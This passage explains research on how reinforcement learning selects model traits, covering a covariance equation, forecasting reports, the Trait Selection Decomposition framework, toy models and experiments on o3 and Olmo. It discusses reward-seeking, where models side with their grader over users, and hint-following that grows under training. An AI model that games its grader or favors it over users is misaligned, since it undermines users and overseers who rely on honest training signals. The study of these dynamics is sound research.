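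change in T = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × change in s]

The covariance is positive when the update favors answers that have the trait. The last term covers changes in the score of a given answer, and it is zero for any trait that depends only on the text.

Suppose a model gives four equally likely answers, and the first two agree with a hint from the user. If an update multiplies the four probabilities by 1.6, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the share of answers that agree with the hint rises from 50% to 65%. This increase of 0.15 equals the covariance between the multiplier and agreement with the hint. It can happen even if the reward depends only on correctness.

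Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with multiple-choice arithmetic problems. The prompts included hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward did not depend on whether the model followed them. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change in how much wrong hints swayed the model. The equation holds for any update, so the match confirms only that sampling can estimate the covariance well. Because the equation needs the probabilities after the update, it can explain a change that has already happened but can't forecast a whole training run.

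*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tries to forecast a behavior's growth during reinforcement learning from the model as it stands beforehand. It estimates the growth per batch as the product of a constant, the share of attempts that show the behavior, and the average advantage of those attempts. A behavior in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 1 would grow a tenth as fast as one in 20% of attempts with an advantage of 0.5. A related equation for the reward itself, with its constant fitted on one run, gave predictions that correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. That is good evidence about behavior that the reward targets, but weaker evidence about traits that only accompany that behavior.

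Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers report verifying it on different training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

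Suppose a trainer runs 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over 10 environments. The model then has 1,000 attempts to improve a trick that works in only one environment. If the same attempts are spread over 1,000 environments, it has only 10. In both cases, the model can use all 10,000 attempts to get better at working out what the grader rewards, provided that what it learns in one environment transfers to the others.

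An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, supports a similar conclusion, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. Under those conditions, reward-seeking can take over if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker with the same task, which its author calls unrealistic. One reader commented that arithmetic also generalizes widely without being a form of reward-seeking. Varied training could therefore strengthen ordinary reasoning as well as, or instead of, attention to the grader.

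Evidence from real training runs is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one run without safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Both experiments compare a model at different points in its training, so neither isolates the effect of variety in the training environments. Doing so would require training the same model on few and on many environments with equal compute.
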